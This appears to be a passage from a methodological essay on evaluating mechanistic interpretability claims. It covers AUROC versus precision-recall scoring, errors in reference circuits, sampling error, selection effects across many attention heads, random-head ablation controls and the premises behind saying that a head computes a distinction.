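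McDermott, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance*, dispute the claim that the area under the precision-recall curve is a better metric than the area under the ROC curve just because positives are rare. They searched more than 1.5 million papers and found 424 that made this claim. Of these, 167 cited no one, and another 135 cited only papers that don't make the claim.

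Their main argument concerns how much each area rises when the ranking improves. Swapping a member with the outsider ranked just above it corrects one member-outsider pair. With 12 members and 132 outsiders, there are 1,584 such pairs, so the AUC rises by 0.0006 wherever the swap happens. The precision-recall area rises by 0.04 if the swap moves the highest-ranked member from second place to first, but by only 0.0001 if it moves the lowest-ranked member from 101st to 100th. The choice between the two areas therefore depends on whether mistakes near the top of the ranking matter more than mistakes lower down.

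McDermott and colleagues also reject the complaint that the AUC looks too high when members are rare. They argue that a metric for comparing methods only needs to give better methods better scores, however high those scores are. They recommend the AUC when misses have serious consequences or when the consequences of errors are not yet known. They recommend the precision-recall area when false positives have serious consequences, as when a laboratory picks a few candidate molecules for expensive experiments.

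Circuit research can fall on either side. The table compares the two rankings that have an AUC of 0.9 with a third that puts eight circuit members at the top and the other four at the very bottom.

| Ranking of the 144 heads | AUC | Precision-recall area | Members in the top 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal scores in both classes | 0.90 | 0.56 | about 6 |
| 13 outsiders first, then all 12 members | 0.90 | 0.31 | 0 |
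| 8 members first, the other 4 last | 0.67 | 0.69 | 8 |

The third ranking is the best for a researcher who plans to study ten heads by hand, and only the precision-recall area shows this. But it is the worst for claiming that the list is complete, because no reasonable criterion would include the last four members. Real methods can have this weakness too. ACDC, for example, tends to miss negative heads, which push the model away from the right answer.

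The precision-recall area is also harder to compare between circuits. If scores are normally distributed and the AUC is 0.9, the area is about 0.56 for a circuit of 12 heads and about 0.7 for one of 26. Because the area averages over the whole curve, the second ranking's 0.31 looks much better than random guessing, even though its first 13 picks are all wrong. A researcher who knows how many heads they will study can instead report the precision for a list of that length.

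### Errors in the answer key

All these indices are calculated as if the list of circuit members were correct. Conmy and colleagues doubted that the published circuits they used were correct, since the people who found them had probably included unnecessary edges and missed important ones. The circuit for the names task, run by itself, had a logit difference of 3.24, compared with 4.11 for the full model.

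With altered inputs, ACDC had its highest AUC, 0.98, on a task where a small model completes the documentation of a Python function. The published circuit for this task, run by itself, had an average logit difference of −1.6, so it tended to favour a wrong variable name, while the full model had +0.48. Its discoverers had suggested the circuit's 37 edges without software to test them. ACDC found a circuit of 258 edges with a logit difference of +0.58. Scored against the published circuit, at least 221 of those edges would be false alarms.

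Even a few errors in a published circuit can noticeably lower the score of a perfect method. Suppose the true circuit has 12 heads, but the published one lists only nine of them, plus three heads that don't belong. Measured against the published list, a method that ranks all 12 true members first and the other heads in random order gets an AUC of 0.86, while one that ranks the 12 listed heads first gets 1.

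The two lists are likely to share mistakes if similar methods produced them. The researchers who found the published circuits relied heavily on patching, and ACDC automates patching. A head that patching can't detect, such as the noise-cancelling head in the earlier example, would be missing from both lists and wrongly count as a correct rejection.

*Criterion M4* reports a perfect precision-recall score for a classifier that one of the project's tests uses to identify circuit members from a model's weights. The paper calls this the strongest possible result. The score shows that the classifier reproduced the labels on heads it hadn't been trained on, but the labels could still be wrong.

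The reference circuit used for scoring also determines which kinds of head a method gets credit for finding. *Efficient Automated Circuit Discovery in Transformers using Contextual Decomposition* (2024) scores its method against manually discovered circuits and attributes the method's higher AUCs to its being better at finding negative heads and backup heads. If the manual circuits had left out those heads, finding them would have lowered the method's score.

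### More than one correct circuit

There may also be no single correct list of components. Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, used ACDC to extract 75 circuits from five language models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. The task was to continue a repeated sequence, for example by predicting "D" after "A B C D … A B C". They extracted circuits separately for four bands of token frequency, from common to rare, and for a mixed control, and ran each extraction three times.

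The circuits from different bands had different edges, but so did circuits from repeated extractions within one band. Edges found in only one band also helped on the others, and in the four larger models, the edges shared by most bands recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. Makou and colleagues conclude that a search method finds one circuit from a family that works equally well. The different edges therefore don't necessarily show that the models process rare tokens differently. To check that their tests could detect real differences, they trained small models to follow two separate rules, and the tests distinguished the two circuits. On the copying task, though, the tests could have missed accuracy differences of one or two percentage points.

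If two circuits of 12 heads do a task equally well and share eight heads, a method that finds one of them perfectly will get four misses and four false alarms when a researcher scores it against the other. Its hit rate is 0.67, its false-alarm rate is 0.03 and its d-prime is 2.3, although it has made no mistake. A better method could avoid these misses and false alarms only by happening to choose the circuit the researcher scores against.

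One remedy is to repeat the extraction and keep only the edges that most runs select, which Makou and colleagues recommend for finding the stable part of a circuit. A researcher could treat those edges as the signal class and leave out any edge that only some runs select, since its membership is unclear. Another remedy is to measure faithfulness instead of using a list of members, as *MIB* does for ordinary models. This requires care about what the circuit includes, because Makou and colleagues found that keeping every outgoing edge of each selected component, instead of only the selected edges, raised a circuit's apparent accuracy by as much as 85 percentage points.

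## What a threshold on d-prime or AUC can and cannot establish

An AUC above a threshold such as 0.85 is not enough to show that a component computes the distinction between the two classes. The thresholds in use differ, and few come with a reason. Chance and selection can also bring a useless head close to them. Even when a head really is above the threshold, this supports only one of the five premises behind the claim that it computes the distinction.

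### The pass marks in use

Mechanistic Validity's *Criterion M4* passes a search method if its AUC for circuit membership is at least 0.85, and rates a d-prime of 2.0 or more as good. If the scores for components inside and outside the circuit are normally distributed with equal variance, an AUC of 0.85 corresponds to a d-prime of 1.47, and a d-prime of 2.0 corresponds to an AUC of 0.92. A method with an AUC of 0.88 would therefore pass, but its d-prime of 1.66 would be too low to rate as good.

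Other pages of the project use different thresholds. One calls d-prime moderate above 1 and strong above 2. Another, *Measurement Validity*, requires an AUC of at least 0.80, but describes a discriminating method as one with a d-prime above 1.5, which it equates with an AUC of about 0.85. It also requires a precision-recall area of at least 0.50, whereas *Criterion M4* calls 0.40 excellent for a circuit of five heads. The project gives no reason for any of these numbers.

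Medical researchers have similar scales. *Cross-classified Multilevel Analysis of Individual Heterogeneity and Discriminatory Accuracy (MAIHDA)* cites one by Hosmer and Lemeshow and proposes its own for judging how much hospitals differ in deaths after a heart attack. *Translational biomarker discovery in clinical metabolomics* offers a third as a rough guide to how useful a biomarker is.

| AUC | d-prime | Hosmer and Lemeshow | Biomarkers | Differences between hospitals |
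|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.65 | 0.54 | – | Poor | Moderate |
| 0.75 | 0.95 | Acceptable | Fair | Very large |
| 0.85 | 1.47 | Excellent | Good | Very large |
| 0.95 | 2.33 | Outstanding | Excellent | Very large |

The hospital scale is based on its authors' experience, and they say that other outcomes may need other standards. *Guidelines for setting cut-off scores in AUC (AUC-GUIDE)* bases its advice on the test's purpose. For an AUC between 0.5 and 0.7, it recommends a criterion that catches at least 80% of cases, which suits screening. With an AUC of 0.70 and normally distributed scores, that criterion would also flag about 54% of healthy people.

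The project set its thresholds for search methods, and there are reasons not to apply them to a component's activity. A search method sorts a fixed set of heads, whereas a researcher chooses the inputs a component has to separate, and that choice alone can double d-prime. An AUC near 0 is a failure for a search method but not for a head. A network can also combine many weak heads, so no single head has to separate the classes well.

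A mark for a component needs a purpose. Suppose a company wants to use a head as an alarm for harmful requests. It wants to catch 90% of them and can tolerate false alarms on 1% of harmless requests. The head then needs

d-prime = z(0.90) − z(0.01) = 1.28 + 2.33 = 3.61

which is an AUC of 0.995. At the same false-alarm rate, a head with an AUC of 0.85 would catch only about 20% of harmful requests, and one with a d-prime of 2.0 would catch 37%. For the claim that a head computes a distinction, there is no cost of this kind from which to derive a mark.

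### Sampling error

An AUC computed on a sample of inputs differs from the value that the researcher would get with unlimited inputs of the same kind. MedCalc, a statistics program, offers two ways to estimate the standard error: one that Hanley and McNeil published in 1982, and one by DeLong and colleagues from 1988, which it recommends. Hanley and McNeil's formula is easy to work by hand. For an AUC of A and n inputs in each class,

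standard error = √(A(1 − A) + (n − 1)(Q₁ − A²) + (n − 1)(Q₂ − A²)) / n

Here Q₁ is the chance that two random signal cases both score above a random noise case, and Q₂ is the chance that a random signal case scores above two random noise cases. Hanley and McNeil approximate Q₁ as A / (2 − A) and Q₂ as 2A² / (1 + A).

The two Q terms account for the overlap between pairs. With 50 inputs per class there are 2,500 pairs, and a single unusual sentence affects 50 of them. If the pairs were independent, an AUC of 0.85 would have a standard error of 0.007. The formula gives 0.039, more than five times as large.

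| Inputs per class | Standard error | 95% interval for an AUC of 0.85 | The same interval as d-prime |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.039 | 0.77 to 0.93 | 1.1 to 2.1 |
| 100 | 0.028 | 0.80 to 0.90 | 1.2 to 1.8 |
| 200 | 0.019 | 0.81 to 0.89 | 1.3 to 1.7 |
| 1,000 | 0.009 | 0.83 to 0.87 | 1.4 to 1.6 |

With 50 inputs per class, the 95% interval around an AUC of 0.85 runs from barely "moderate" to "strong" on the project's d-prime scale. A head with a true AUC of 0.80 would score at least 0.85 by chance about one time in eight. To be reasonably sure the true value is at least 0.85, a researcher would need an estimate of about 0.91. *Measurement Validity* accepts a score as stable if its 95% interval is no wider than 0.10, which takes nearly 120 inputs per class at an AUC of 0.85.

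The calculation assumes independent inputs. If the 50 sentences in a class come from five templates, and scores within a template have a correlation of 0.3, the sentences carry about as much information as 14 independent ones, and the standard error roughly doubles. Resampling whole templates with replacement, instead of single sentences, gives an interval that accounts for this correlation.

### The best of 144 heads

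Researchers rarely measure just one head. Suppose none of GPT-2 Small's 144 heads carries any information about the class, and their scores are independent of each other. Each head's AUC then varies around 0.5 with a standard deviation of

√((2n + 1) / (12n²))

This is 0.132 for 10 inputs per class and 0.058 for 50. The highest of 144 independent normal values is on average about 2.6 standard deviations above the mean. With 50 inputs per class, the best useless head therefore has an AUC of about 0.65. With 10, the same calculation gives about 0.85. (An exact count of the possible rankings gives 0.84, or 0.86 if the researcher accepts separation in either direction.)

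An AUC of 0.85 from 10 inputs per class is roughly what the best of 144 uninformative heads would reach by chance. Searching more components raises this chance maximum. Even with 50 inputs per class, the best of 16,000 independent uninformative neurons would have an AUC of about 0.73. Real components share information, so the effective number of independent tries is smaller than the number of components.

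The simplest remedy is to choose the head on one half of the sentences and compute its AUC on the other half. A useless head that was chosen by chance will then have an AUC of 0.5 on average. The standard error will be larger, because the final AUC uses only half of the sentences.

A permutation test uses all the sentences. The researcher shuffles the class labels, recomputes the AUC of every head, and keeps only the highest. After a thousand shuffles, the threshold for the best head is the value that 5% of these maxima exceed. Every head gets the same shuffled labels, so the test accounts for heads that share information. If the sentences come from templates that belong to one class each, the researcher has to shuffle labels between whole templates, so that all sentences from a template keep the same label.

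For 144 independent heads, this mark would be about 0.92 with 10 inputs per class and 0.69 with 50. If the aim is only to rule out chance, a fixed mark of 0.85 is therefore too low with 10 inputs per class and higher than necessary with 50. An AUC above the mark for shuffled labels could still result from a confound such as sentence length.

### Comparing with random components

Once a researcher has removed some heads and measured the damage, shuffled labels are no longer the right comparison. Removing almost any heads does some damage, so the question is whether the chosen heads do more than others would. The usual control is to remove random sets of the same size from the same layers. If k of B random sets do at least as much damage as the chosen one, then

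p = (k + 1) / (B + 1)

Huang (2026), in *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?*, applied this to GPT-2 Small. The model had to continue a repeated list of four words. Huang set each of the 144 heads to zero in turn on 100 examples and chose the five that most lowered the log-probability of the right word. On 100 other examples, removing one of these five lowered it by 0.412 on average, compared with 0.029 for random sets of five heads and 0.051 for random sets from the same layers. None of the 1,000 random sets of either kind lowered it as much as the chosen five, so p is 1/1,001, or about 0.001.

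This is good evidence that the five heads matter more than most. But Huang removed the heads one at a time and averaged the effects, so the test doesn't show what happens when all five are removed together. If the heads can compensate for one another's removal, removing all five could do much more damage than these averages suggest.

Smaller experiments can be hard to interpret. Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026), in *Many Biases, One Circuit*, studied why language models abandon a correct answer when the prompt hints at a wrong one, as in "I think the answer is B". They patched attention heads with activity recorded on the same prompt without the hint and counted how many answers returned to the correct option. In three models, patching the eight best heads together reversed 69% to 92% of the errors, while patching random sets of eight reversed at most 8%. But in a small Gemma model, patching three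 heads that attend to the hinted option reversed 17 of 76 errors, and patching three random heads from the same group of layers reversed 10.

Without the comparison to random heads, 17 out of 76 might look like a clear effect. The strength of the evidence depends on which errors each set of heads reversed. If the 10 errors reversed by the random heads were all among the 17 reversed by the chosen heads, a paired test would give p = 0.016. If the two groups of errors didn't overlap, it would give about 0.25. Neither p-value would apply to random heads in general, because with only one random set the formula above can't give a p below 0.5.

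The spread among random sets can be large. *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure* (2026) removed heads that a screening method had picked and compared them with ten random sets from the same layers. On the "successor" task, removing the picked heads lowered OLMo 1B's accuracy by 80.5 percentage points, while removing a random set lowered it by 57.5 on average, with a standard deviation of 18.1. The drop from the picked heads was therefore 1.4 times the average random drop, though it had looked twice as large when compared with a single random set.

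In Pythia 1B, the drop was 38 points for the picked heads and averaged 21 points for the random sets. The ratio of 1.8 is higher than OLMo's 1.4, but the evidence is weaker because the drops for the random sets had a standard deviation of 29.5 points, with one set dropping 73. The drop for the picked heads was therefore only about 0.6 standard deviations larger than the random average, compared with 1.3 in OLMo. Like the average logit difference, a ratio of means can mislead because it ignores the spread.

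*Spectral Probe-Circuits* (2026) recommends at least five random sets when their effect is large or goes in an unexpected direction, and considers one sufficient when the effect is small. In OLMo 1B, eight random sets gave results within about one percentage point of each other, so any one of them would have been enough. But a researcher who has drawn only one set doesn't know how much the others would vary.

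Testing several hypotheses requires many more random sets. *What Do Visual-Head Discovery Scores Actually Find?* (2026) compared each set of 100 attention heads in a vision-language model with 20 random sets, so the smallest possible p was 1/21 = 0.048. For any of 12 settings to be significant at 0.05 after the Holm correction for multiple tests, the smallest p must be at most 0.05/12 = 0.0042, which requires at least 239 random sets. The paper used 250 for two of its settings. The type of match also mattered. One set of heads did better than all 20 random sets matched on both layer and attention to the image, but it did not beat all 20 matched only on layer.

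The same comparison works for circuits. Rai and Ganguly's six-head circuit for classifying particle jets had an AUC of 0.953 with all other heads removed. They also tried 200 random sets of six heads, which had an average AUC of 0.869 and a standard deviation of 0.125. A pass mark of 0.85 would be below the average for heads picked at random. Eight of the random sets did at least as well as the circuit, which makes p = 9/201 = 0.045. (The likely coding error in their tests of pairs may affect these values too.)

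*Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, by Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues, turns such comparisons into formal tests. The researcher first chooses what share of random circuits a good circuit should beat, then uses a binomial test to check whether the observed share is significantly higher. The jet circuit beat 192 of 200. A result that good would be very unlikely if its true share were only 90% (p below 0.01), but unremarkable if it were 95%. The data therefore support the claim that the jet circuit beats more than 90% of random circuits, but not that it beats more than 95%.

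The choice of random circuits also matters in their framework, because larger ones are harder to beat and some will contain the whole candidate circuit. Shi and colleagues propose three stricter tests, which compare a circuit with an ideal instead of random circuits. Circuits built into a model by hand generally matched the ideal. Of four circuits found in trained models, one passed two of these tests and another passed the test for unnecessary connections. A circuit can therefore be far better than random and still be incomplete or contain parts it doesn't need.

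### From a high AUC to a claim about computation

Suppose a head has an AUC of 0.90 on "Anna" and "Tom" sentences, and a researcher concludes that it computes which name is right. The conclusion depends on five premises:

1. The true AUC is above the mark.
2. The two classes differ only in which name is right.
3. The model uses the head's signal to choose the name.
4. The distinction arises in this head and not in an earlier component.
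5. All of this also holds for other sentences.

Raising the threshold on d-prime or AUC strengthens only the evidence that a head's signal separates the two classes. A head can have an AUC of 1 even if it detects a confound, nothing downstream uses its signal, or it copies an earlier result.

The evidence for a true AUC above the mark is an interval from held-out sentences whose lower end is above it.

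Showing that the classes differ only in the right name takes a well-matched contrast set, and it is easy to calculate how bad a match would be enough to explain the result. If a head responds only to a cue that is either present or absent, then

AUC = 0.5 + (share of signal cases with the cue − share of noise cases with the cue) / 2

A head that detects only commas would therefore reach an AUC of 0.90 if commas appeared in 90% of the "Anna" sentences and 10% of the "Tom" sentences. The researcher can calculate this value for every cue they can count. If the value is high, they can then compute the head's AUC separately for sentences with and without the cue. The comma detector's AUC would drop to 0.5 in both groups. A text-only classifier may reveal cues that nobody has thought of.

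To show that the model uses the signal, the researcher must show that ablating the head reduces separation more than ablating random heads in the same layer does. The ablation must also remove the intended head's output. GPT-2 joins the outputs of a layer's 12 heads into a list of 768 numbers, then multiplies the list by a matrix that mixes them. Huang found code that set 64 of the numbers to zero after this multiplication instead of before it, which deletes a slice of every head's contribution instead of all of one head's. The damage measured this way had a correlation of 0.057 with the damage from the correct ablation, and the two lists of the five heads whose ablation did the most damage had no head in common.

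An intervention that lowers performance on one task may lower it on every task. Huang therefore subtracted the chosen heads' effect on simple addition problems from their effect on the copying task. The difference was 0.139, larger than for most random sets of heads but not convincingly so (p = 0.078). In a larger repeat that Huang had committed to in advance, it fell to 0.056 (p = 0.274). In a smaller model, DistilGPT2, heads chosen the same way passed this test (p = 0.001). Huang concludes that the GPT-2 heads have a real effect on copying, but that the evidence doesn't show that the effect is specific to copying, let alone what the heads compute.

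To test whether the distinction arises in the head, the researcher can compare probes on its inputs and its output, or trace the route from one component to the next. Tracing a route needs random controls too. In the small Gemma model, the three heads that attend to the hint reversed 17 errors, but only 1 when the researchers froze three later heads. Freezing the same later heads also reduced the random set's effect from 10 errors to 3. The later heads pass on the effects of many earlier ones, so the result doesn't establish a dedicated route from the three that attend to the hint.

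Whether the result holds for other sentences depends on how different they are. The same study ranked heads using three of its four types of hint and tested the best eight on the fourth. In two models, those heads still reversed 60% to 98% of the errors. When the models answered open questions instead of multiple-choice ones, patching the circuit reversed only 15.6% of errors in Gemma and 7.1% in Llama, compared with 7.1% and 5.4% for the best random sets. These results are therefore good evidence for a claim about "hints in multiple-choice questions" but not for one about flattery or agreement in general.

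The five premises are also less likely to be true together than any one of them is alone. If a researcher gives each premise a probability of 0.8 given the ones before it, the probability that all five are true is 0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33. Weaker claims require fewer premises. "The head's activity separates these two sets of sentences" requires only the first, and "the model relies on this head to separate these two sets" requires the first and third, although a model can rely on a head whose AUC is not high.

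### When the value is below the mark

A low AUC is weak evidence that a component is irrelevant, as the earlier examples of the noise-cancelling head and the pronoun component showed. The AUC may also be low because the researcher measured the component at the wrong word.

Weak components can also discriminate well together. If ten heads have independent noise and each has a d-prime of 0.5, each has an AUC of only 0.64. Together they have a d-prime of √10 × 0.5 = 1.58 and an AUC of 0.87. A researcher who applied an AUC threshold of 0.85 to each head would discard all ten, even though their combined AUC exceeds it.

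A head can fall below a threshold because the test used too few inputs. With 10 inputs per class, a head with a true AUC of 0.90 would score below 0.85 about a quarter of the time. To argue that a head carries no information about the class, a researcher needs a narrow interval around 0.5, not just a score below the threshold. With 1,000 inputs per class and an observed AUC of 0.50, the interval is 0.475 to 0.525. If the scores are normal with equal spread, this rules out a d-prime above about 0.09 for that particular reading of the head.

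A score above or below a threshold does not establish whether the model uses a head, so a threshold is most useful for deciding which components to ablate first. Even this is unnecessary in a small model, where every head can be ablated quickly. Huang's whole experiment on GPT-2 Small, including all 144 ablations and the random controls, took 199 seconds on a single desktop-class processor. Testing every feature in a model with millions of learned features would take far longer, so a researcher may need some way to shorten the list. Ablating a random sample of the features below the threshold would then show how many important ones the threshold misses.
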